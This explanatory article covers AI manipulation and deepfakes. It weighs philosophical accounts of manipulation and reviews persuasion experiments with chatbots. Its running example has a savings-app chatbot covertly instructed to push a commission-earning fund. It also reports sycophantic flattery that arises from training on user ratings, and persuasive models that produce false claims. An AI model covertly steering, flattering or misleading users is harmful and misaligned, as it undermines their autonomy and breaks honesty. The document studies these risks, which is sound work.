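# Loss of autonomy through manipulation by language models and deepfakes

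## What does it mean to lose autonomy to a chatbot or a fake video?

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning, and to recognise those beliefs and choices as their own. Two recent technologies, language models and deepfakes, have raised the worry that people may lose some of this capacity. Language models are AI systems that produce text, and some of them power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Deepfakes are audio, images or video in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they did not. Psychologists and computer scientists measure how much these technologies change opinions and decisions, while philosophers and lawyers argue about which kinds of influence wrong a person, and why.

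Suppose a saver asks the chatbot in her savings app how to split £1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier growth fund. The company that runs the app earns a commission on the growth fund and has instructed the chatbot to favour that fund without telling customers. The saver had meant to put £400 into the growth fund, but after ten minutes of friendly conversation she puts in £700.

Something close to this has already happened in experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial experiments, participants split a hypothetical sum between two invented funds, discussed the choice with a model that had a covert goal of promoting one of them, and then split the sum again. Companies also have a commercial motive for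 this kind of persuasion. OpenAI began a trial of advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a paper on sponsored recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a title from a real catalogue, some of them with the help of a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose sponsored books.

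### Two accounts of autonomy

The saver may have lost autonomy, or self-government, as well as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups. A person needs certain competences, such as rational thought and self-control, and the desires and values she acts on must be authentic, meaning that they are in some sense her own.

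The most influential account of authenticity is based on whether people endorse their desires on reflection. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's version, someone acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. An addicted smoker who wishes she did not crave cigarettes does not smoke autonomously, though she may govern the rest of her life well. The saver's loss of autonomy, if she has suffered one, is likewise limited to one decision.

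This account has a gap, because the saver would probably still endorse her split the next morning and defend it with reasons the chatbot supplied. Her reflection may be as compromised as the choice it is supposed to check, and checking it with further reflection starts a regress. Some philosophers respond by adding a condition about how a person came to want what she wants. For the saver, that suggests a more demanding test of whether she would still endorse the split once she knew about the commission and the instruction.

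The relational account starts from cases in which endorsing one's own desires seems insufficient for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who dresses, entertains and moves house as her husband prefers, counts her own interests as less important than his, and seems entirely content to do so. She passes Frankfurt's test for autonomy, but many feminist philosophers think she is not autonomous and look to her social conditions to explain why. On causal versions of the view, relationships and upbringing help or stunt the capacity for autonomy. On constitutive versions, social conditions are part of autonomy itself, so a person without real power over the direction of her life lacks autonomy whatever she thinks about her situation.

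Suppose every source of financial advice within the saver's reach earned commission on the growth fund. A causal theorist would expect her judgement about money to develop badly. A constitutive theorist could say that she already lacks autonomy in this area, even when the chatbot happens to give honest advice. One problem with the constitutive view is that it can deny autonomy to people who have thought hard about their constraints and accepted them. Uma Narayan, for example, objects to treating women who veil as dupes. The endorsement account is easier to apply to a single conversation, but the relational account is more useful when a few chatbots become the everyday advisers of millions of people, because the supply of independent advice could shrink even if no single conversation were manipulative.

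### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion, nudging

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a belief or choice by communication. It is rational when it gives the saver reasons she can examine and reject, as when the chatbot sets out the fees, past returns and risks of both funds. Manipulation bypasses or impairs her reasoning, for example by playing on a fear of being left behind, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. Deception deliberately causes her to hold a false belief, as when the company has the chatbot tell her that the growth fund has never had a losing year. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, for example if the app will lock her savings unless she buys. Nudging changes how the options appear without removing any of them or making them much harder or more expensive to choose, as when the app lists the growth fund first.

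Coercion may well be the gravest of these for the saver's money, but it doesn't interfere with her reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out that a threat works only because its target understands it and draws the sensible conclusion. A coerced saver could explain afterwards exactly why she bought the fund, while a manipulated saver either could not explain it or would leave out the influence that mattered.

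It is harder to say whether nudges are manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who introduced the term, give the example of a cafeteria that puts some foods at eye level. A common defence is that some food has to be at eye level, just as some fund has to come first in the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, the company has to list the funds in some order, but that does not settle whether it may choose the order that earns it the most. Susser and his co-authors count a nudge as manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. A list that the company has secretly tuned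 to each customer's anxieties meets that standard, while an alphabetical list does not.

### What the technology adds to older propaganda

Advertisers and governments manipulated people long before language models existed, and a message written by a model may be no more persuasive than one written by a person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda had an effect of 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by humans. Language models have mostly changed other aspects of manipulation.

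Many tools for making fake images and voices cost little or nothing, require no technical skill and allow anonymous use. But distributing a message often costs more than writing it, as Bengio and colleagues also note, so cheap production matters less than it first appears. A savings app avoids much of the distribution cost because its customers come to it.

A chatbot can also hold a live conversation. Unlike a poster, which makes the same appeal to everyone, it can respond to each objection the saver raises, and she may reveal along the way that she is worried about her pension. In 2019, before chatbots of the present kind existed, Susser and colleagues described websites as settings for choice that adapt to each visitor and learn from each visit. Their description fits a chatbot better than it fitted most websites of the time.

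The third addition is the realistic imitation of people. Propagandists could already forge letters, and they can now also fake a familiar voice on the telephone. In one study that Bengio's team cite, participants who talked for five minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded, mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to spot than text or audio alone.

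### The user, the viewer and the person in the picture

Suppose the company now adds to its campaign a deepfake video in which a well-known investor recommends the growth fund. The investor never recommended it. Somebody's autonomy may now be at stake in three positions, and the saver occupies two of them.

A chatbot user takes part in the influence by asking questions, answering them and disclosing things about herself, and the exchange may affect how she reasons. A fake video can mislead a viewer without any participation from her. It gives her false evidence, so she may reason flawlessly from an event that never happened. She can also lose autonomy by becoming so wary of fakes that she dismisses a genuine recording.

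The investor's position is different, because the video may not change any of the investor's own beliefs or choices. The company has taken some control over what the investor appears to say, and to whom. This is not obviously a loss of autonomy if autonomy is a capacity to reason and choose. Anyone who claims it is must explain why authority over one's own likeness is part of governing one's own life. That explanation cannot rest on viewers being fooled. Bengio and colleagues observe that some synthetic content does harm even when everybody can identify it as synthetic, and sexual deepfakes are the clearest example. Better detection would help the saver but might do little for the person depicted.

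### How experiments measure influence

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments, which report their results in three main units. The table uses invented figures for an experiment in which researchers randomly assign 1,000 savers to talk to the steering chatbot or read a neutral fact sheet. The fact-sheet readers are the control group, the people who do not get the treatment being tested.

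| Invented example | Control group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Savers | 500 | 500 |
| Average share in growth fund, before | 40% | 40% |
| Average share in growth fund, after | 43% | 51% |
| Standard deviation of the final shares | 20 points | 20 points |
| Savers who then invest their own money | 200 | 250 |

The chatbot group moved by 11 points, but the control group moved by 3 without any chatbot, perhaps because reading about funds makes the bolder fund less frightening. The chatbot's effect is therefore 51 − 43 = 8 percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages or between two averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

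Whether a shift of 8 percentage points is large depends on how much people's answers differ to begin with. The standard deviation measures how widely answers scatter around their average. Here it is 20 points, so the shift is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average saver in the chatbot group is above about 66% of the control group. With a standard deviation of 32, the same shift would be only 0.25 standard deviations.

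For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether savers invest their own money, researchers often compare groups using an odds ratio. In the control group, 200 savers invested and 300 did not, which gives odds of 0.67. In the chatbot group, 250 invested and 250 did not, which gives odds of 1. The odds ratio is 1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.5, where 1.0 would mean no difference. The share of savers who invested rose from 40% to 50%, which is a 25% increase, not the 50% a reader might infer from the odds ratio. If only 2% of the control group had invested, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to about 3%.

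The control group's task can matter as much as the unit. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that also leaned towards one fund, so an odds ratio of 1.0 would mean that the model had no more influence than the cards, not that it had none. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a British experiment in which all three groups talked to the same persuasive chatbot and only the disclosure beforehand differed, so a gap between the groups measures the effect of the disclosure.

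One outcome in the DeepMind experiments is a "flip", a move across the midpoint of the scale in the direction the model was pushing. By this measure, a saver who goes from 49 to 51 has flipped but one who goes from 5 to 45 has not, even though the conversation may have influenced her far more.

### Two questions

An 8-percentage-point shift could come from a clear explanation of compound growth or from a well-targeted scare tactic, so the size of the shift doesn't show whether people were manipulated. Akbulut's team therefore call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy and count manipulative tactics separately. This leaves two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is how large the influence is, both in experiments and in ordinary life, where people can close the app or ask a friend.

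The second is whether the influence is a separate kind of harm. If the growth fund collapses, the saver suffers an outcome harm, which follows from the choice she made. But suppose the fund does well, and she would have put in £700 anyway. Susser and colleagues hold that hidden steering would still have interfered with her autonomy. That would be a process harm, which lies in how the company influenced her, whatever the result. A sceptic will ask what she is supposed to have lost in that case.

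## What separates manipulation from persuasion?

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, which affects what anyone can say about the saver and her chatbot. They are trying to explain behaviour as varied as lies, guilt trips, flattery, nagging and playing on fear. Four accounts dominate the debate, and each explains some of this behaviour well but has trouble with the rest.

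### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. The target either doesn't notice the influence, or notices it but misunderstands it because the manipulator has undermined an assumption she could normally rely on. In their longer paper, manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in decision-making, but the only strict requirement is that the influence be hidden. A companion article, *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), makes exploiting those weaknesses part of the definition too.

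Susser and colleagues argue for this with two cases about a woman who loves martinis but agrees that she shouldn't drink. In the first, her friends parade martinis in front of her until she has one. In the second, her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues think that only the friends with the articles manipulate her, even though the articles are accurate and she does what she thinks best. She can see what the friends with the martinis are doing and take it into account, but she can't do that with the articles because she doesn't know that her friends are using them to influence her.

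Sunstein objects that hiddenness is hard to define, and asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and his co-authors reply that a rough understanding is enough, and that most smokers can tell why the pictures are there. But the same pictures would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print them, hoping to drive smokers to drink. By the same reasoning, the saver needs to know that her chatbot is selling something, but not how it works.

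Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) collects cases of manipulation in which nothing is hidden from the target. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why she is seeing them but still begins to wonder whether she should have children.

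Susser and his co-authors deny that open influence of this kind is manipulation. They argue that if Janice could not resist the guilt, her father coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason. These two options don't seem to cover Zaire's case. Nobody has coerced her, but the adverts don't offer her much of a reason, good or bad. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues also point out in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023) that knowing about an automated influence need not cancel its effect, so a person can notice it without being able to control it.

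Klenk also objects that whether influence is hidden depends too much on the target. Suppose the company steers two savers in the same way, but one of them sees a leaked email about the commission. On the hidden-influence account, the company has manipulated only the saver who didn't see it. Susser and colleagues can accept this, because they think manipulation, like deception and unlike lying, has to succeed. They use a separate term, "manipulative practice", for a strategy that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, and the company has used one on both savers. This answers the objection about the leaked email, but not the one about the guilt trip.

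### Faulty mental states

Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that manipulators lead people astray. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to those relevant to the matter at hand. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Noggle defines acting manipulatively as trying to make someone fall short of these standards.

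The account works best in his example of Jack and Jill. Jill is anxious that her employer may lay people off. She and Jack are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack brings up the lay-offs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Even if everything he says is true, he manipulates her by focusing her attention on her job when the decision has nothing to do with it.

An appeal to emotion is not always manipulative. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail is working on the listener's emotions, but Noggle does not call this manipulation if the speaker thinks the children's suffering deserves the attention. On his account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the speaker means to move the listener, so no list of techniques could settle the question.

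Noggle measures that direction by the influencer's own standards. He compares manipulation to lying, since a person who sincerely says something false is mistaken but not a liar. On this view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone, though Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse. A salesman who honestly thinks the saver's caution is silly could likewise excite her about the growth fund without manipulating her. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, which would make manipulation easier for outsiders to identify but would also count some honest mistakes as manipulation.

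Nagging is harder for Noggle to explain. A teenager nags for a new phone, and the parent, who understands what is going on, buys it for the sake of peace. The parent's beliefs, desires and emotions are not obviously faulty. In a 2025 book, discussed in his own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle broadens his account so that manipulation works by inducing any kind of mistake. Giving in to pressure is then a mistake of weak will, because the parent knows she should hold out but doesn't. This fits some parents, but others may decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and it's hard to say what mistake they have made.

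### Carelessness

Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. On his account, someone acts manipulatively when he uses a method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. A car salesman may know that his customer has excellent reasons to buy the car. He still manipulates her if he relies on flattery and would have done so whether or not it helped her see those reasons.

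This works well for open commercial influence. Klenk discusses notifications from the meditation app Headspace, which are in plain sight and need not give anyone a false belief. On his account, the designers act manipulatively if they would have sent the notifications to keep people using the app even if the messages had not shown users any reason to meditate. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because many manipulators plan with great care.

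Klenk's definition seems to count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation, though hardly anyone would call it that. The candidate wears a smart suit because it makes a good impression, even though one day in a suit tells the employer very little about them. Klenk accepts that the definition also covers parents who get small children to do things without explaining why, and a great deal of ordinary selling. He replies that manipulation is not always wrong. This is consistent, but if so much harmless behaviour is manipulative, then showing that a chatbot manipulates people is not enough to show that anything has gone wrong.

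### Pressure

The remaining account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Its best example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced he should take it, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. The doctor has not coerced him, since he could have refused without serious consequences, but she has not persuaded him of anything about the drug either.

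The account also explains nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, but it doesn't explain Iago, who ruins Othello with hints and a misplaced handkerchief, without needing to pressure him. Most of its defenders therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Even that claim may be too strong, because a customer who tells her bank that she will leave unless it lowers its fees is applying pressure, but few people would accuse her of manipulating the bank.

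One could combine the accounts. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, but this leaves it unclear what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no strict definition will work, because cases of manipulation only resemble one another to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, finding the feature of an influence that people are complaining about and asking whether it is objectionable matters more than agreeing on a definition. This seems sensible for chatbots, where people sometimes complain about a hidden sponsor and sometimes about a tone of voice.

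### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

The company in the saver's case had an aim, so it is easy to say who manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder example. An algorithm tests different content, layouts and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever makes them buy more or stay longer. It may settle on a combination that no person chose but that anyone would call manipulative if a person had.

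The hidden-influence and faulty-state accounts both require a human aim. Susser and colleagues argue that people expect to be unaware of some causes of their behaviour, but do not expect other people to secretly interfere with their decisions, so influence that is hidden by accident does not count as manipulation. Noggle's 1996 account requires an intention to lead someone astray. If the company tells its chatbot to push the growth fund, the company's aim is enough, and the chatbot is its tool. If the chatbot picked up its tricks without instructions, it is not a manipulator under either account. Klenk's *Ethics of Generative AI and Manipulation* (2025) calls this a "false negative" for accounts based on trickery, since the influence on the user may be the same.

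People may be able to manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem meant to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, then the lack of a conscious plan does not by itself rule out manipulation by a chatbot.

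The training objective, meaning whatever the developers reward during training, could take the place of the plan. Deception normally requires an intention to cause a false belief, but *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) instead defines it as systematically causing false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, and looks for that outcome in the system's training or functioning. Carelessness can be treated the same way, by asking whether training would have favoured certain replies even if those replies had shown users no reasons at all.

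Klenk at first suggested a broader claim. He wrote that most AI systems do not grasp causality, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another, so it is unclear whether they could aim to reveal reasons to anyone. If they cannot, even a clear explanation of compound growth would be manipulative coming from a chatbot. This claim was more plausible before the current language models, which can set out and criticise the reasons for and against an investment. One can also blame developers directly for taking too little care over how their system would influence people.

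A simpler option is to judge influence by its effect and ignore intentions and training. Some versions of the pressure account allow this, because a user may find a chatbot's pleading hard to refuse whether or not anyone planned it. Others refer to "deliberate and calculated" pressure, which makes human intent relevant again. But if effects alone were enough, a misprint in a brochure would manipulate every investor it misled. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post by Klenk, avoids this problem by discussing only influence that is not accidental. Knowing the training objective helps to distinguish a habit that training rewarded from a stray remark, but outsiders rarely know enough about a system's training to do this with confidence.

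### Four test cases

The following cases all take place in the savings app.

- **A flood of facts.** The company wants to sell the growth fund and conceals this. Its chatbot gives the saver forty accurate facts in the fund's favour and omits its past losses, which the company knows to be relevant.
- **A labelled emotional appeal.** The app shows a photograph of a pensioner in a cold flat and states that the picture is there to make savers worry about retirement. The company thinks they ought to worry, but it chose this picture only because it raised deposits in tests.
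- **A kind lie.** The company has the chatbot tell the saver that most people her age have three months' wages in reserve. The company knows this is false and only wants her to build up a reserve that she really does need.
- **Undesigned flattery.** The developers trained the chatbot to give replies that users rate highly. Nobody wanted it to flatter people, but users liked flattery, and it now tells the saver that her plan to put everything into the growth fund is brilliant.

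| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Carelessness | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of facts | Yes: the aim is secret | Yes: the company omits relevant facts on purpose | Yes: the company chose the facts to sell the fund | No |
| Labelled emotional appeal | No: the aim is in the open | No: the company thinks the worry is appropriate | Yes: the company chose the picture for its effect | No |
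| Kind lie | Yes: the saver cannot see the lie | Yes: the company intends a false belief | Yes: the lie does not show her the real reasons to save | No |
| Undesigned flattery | No: nobody meant to hide anything | No: nobody meant to lead her astray | Yes, if the training objective can stand in for a person's choice | No |

Small changes to the cases would alter several of these verdicts. If the chatbot said it was there to sell the growth fund, its long list of facts would no longer be a clear case of hidden influence, though the saver might be no better at noticing what was missing. If the company sincerely thought the past losses were irrelevant, Noggle would not call the omission manipulative. If the company had picked each fact because it was a good reason to buy, Klenk would not object either. This case matters in practice because packing a conversation with factual claims is one of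 the more effective ways for a chatbot to change opinions.

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the kind lie. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making, which is a little too strong, since the saver may reason perfectly well from the false figure she heard. Barnhill's version of the faulty-state account also leaves room for doubt, because she adds that the fault must typically, or in the circumstances probably, go against the target's interests. By contrast, Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that a system with a good aim, such as better health, may still pursue it by manipulative means.

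The pressure account does not classify any of the four messages as manipulation, because the saver can ignore them all without consequence. It would classify the chatbot's behavior as manipulation if the chatbot sent sulky messages whenever she tried to close the app.

### What a change of opinion leaves open

A shift in opinion does not by itself show manipulation, so a researcher who tested these four messages on savers would need further evidence, which would depend on the account of manipulation she used. To establish hidden influence, she would need to know what savers thought the chatbot was trying to do. For Noggle's account, she would need to know what the company believed about the fund. For Klenk's, she would need evidence of why the company chose, or the training process produced, one message rather than another. For the pressure account, she would need evidence that savers felt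 refusing would have bad consequences for them.

In the Google DeepMind experiments with the two invented funds, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, so Susser and colleagues could reasonably count a resulting shift as manipulation. Noggle's standard would be harder to meet. Counting appeals to fear in the transcripts would not be enough, because fear may be the right response to a risky fund, and it is unclear whether the model has any view about how much fear is appropriate.

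The absence of a change also doesn't show that nobody behaved manipulatively. If the savers had not changed their behaviour at all, Susser and colleagues would say that the company had only attempted manipulation. Noggle and Klenk judge the attempt itself, so on their view the company could still have acted manipulatively towards every saver.

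## How far can a conversation with a chatbot change opinions and actions?

In experiments that paid people to take part, those who spent about ten minutes discussing a political issue with a chatbot that argued for one side moved towards that side by roughly 10 percentage points on average. Most of this shift faded within months. Similar conversations also led some people to sign petitions and give away small sums of money, but the chatbots that changed opinions the most were not the ones that prompted the most action.

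### Opinions about policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports the largest experiments of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 language models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the opinion again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two rounds and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes.

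Some participants in the *Levers* experiments only read a 200-word message written by a model. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than reading its message, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. The conversations were 41% and 52% more effective, which means that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points, around two-thirds as much as a whole conversation. Two American studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction, but the *Levers* experiments were very large, which made a gap of three points easier to detect.

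Voters seem harder to move on candidates than on policies. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 American citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers then randomly assigned each one a chatbot that favoured one of the two candidates. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average effect at 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

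People who began on the other side moved further. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters shifted almost four points towards Harris, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. Lin's team also found double-digit effects in a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump by late 2024 and probably very little about psychedelics policy, which may explain much of the difference.

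Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which on a realistic estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison needs some care because these results are measured in points on a preference scale, and someone who moves from 20 to 24 in her support for Harris still votes for Trump. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told reporters that the effects were large enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions. Whether they are depends on how many voters are near the middle of the scale.

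### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The *Levers* experiments give some support to the common worry that chatbots will become irresistible as developers build larger models. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, its effect on opinions grew by about 1.6 percentage points. But two versions of GPT-4o, about equal in size but given different further training by OpenAI, were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less than that.

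The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among the first model's replies. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. The small model Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to 9, catching up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models. Training a model to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations made no reliable difference. People who want a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need one of the largest models or its maker's permission.

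Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. In the *Levers* experiments, some models knew a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This made the models only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no form of personalisation added more than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that GPT-4's written messages worked about equally well with and without personal data, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from customised messages. These results differ from the view of most scholars, as reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, that tailoring political messages to their audience makes them more persuasive.

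These results concern information that a model receives in advance. Without it, a chatbot can still respond to what the user types, so the comparison doesn't show how persuasive a chatbot would be if it knew nothing about the user. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that has talked to the same person for a year and knows about her divorce.

Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies in the *Levers* experiments. This produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some methods that psychologists think highly of, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than this basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 percentage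 points of opinion change. According to Vargiu and Nai, Lin's team compared 27 rhetorical strategies in its own conversations and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success.

Findings differ on whether using facts makes chatbots more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) copied the *Levers* instruction word for word and found that it did not increase persuasion overall. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They also rated the conversations for ten strategies. Suggesting concrete political actions had the strongest association with opinion change, while citing sources and numbers had almost none.

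Cause and effect may be reversed in that last finding, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative to someone who already seems to agree. Chen and colleagues warn against reading it as causal. They also point out that Lin's team tested the importance of facts by forbidding a chatbot to use them. Such a ban may make a model generally worse at conversation, which would exaggerate the importance of the facts themselves. The safest conclusion seems to be that dense factual argument is an effective way for many models to persuade people, but that instructing a model to use it can backfire.

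### The cost in accuracy

An automated fact-checker, which agreed closely with professional human fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the *Levers* experiments as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower.

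Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the best model, instructions, training and personalisation. The effect would be 15.9 percentage points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the chatbot's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims do not appear to have made the chatbots more persuasive, even though invented evidence can be made to fit any argument. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones did not add to the persuasive effect, and a model instructed to fabricate was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. The errors look more like a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs short of true ones. Lin's chatbots made errors despite instructions to stick to facts, and in all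 three countries those that supported right-wing candidates made more of them.

Most of these errors are not deception, because nobody told the models to make them. But a listener who believes them still reasons from false premises, and may change her vote as a result.

### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with people who are good at persuasion. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants gave their opinion on one of ten British policy proposals, then chatted by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. The researchers instructed the AI models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue using facts. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

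The researchers gave the human side many advantages. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose their issues and which side to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary online workers who had competed over three weeks.

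| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions | Lead of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

No single person among the ordinary workers, tournament winners and debaters had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

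Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

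The human debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the debaters' length. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took around a minute and a half to write about 54. The limits cut the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, and its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

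So the AI's advantage seems to have come from saying more in the same conversation. At human speed and length, it was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, but no more so. The experiment doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers changed both. They had also disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from using AI-written text. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers could send a lot more than 54 words at a time, which might reduce the AI's advantage.

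### Why earlier studies found a tie

Only a year earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and human persuaders were about equal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

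The mix of studies in the average can explain much of this. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, so the models could not answer objections or present many facts over several rounds. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were several generations old by 2025. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the tie averages findings that pointed in different directions. After accounting for the model and the topic, Hölbling and colleagues found that interactive conversations gave the models an advantage, though they caution that twelve data points are very few for such an analysis.

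*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang from 2023, which covered 121 experiments and found that AI and humans had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour. Because of its date, the meta-analysis provides little evidence about current chatbots.

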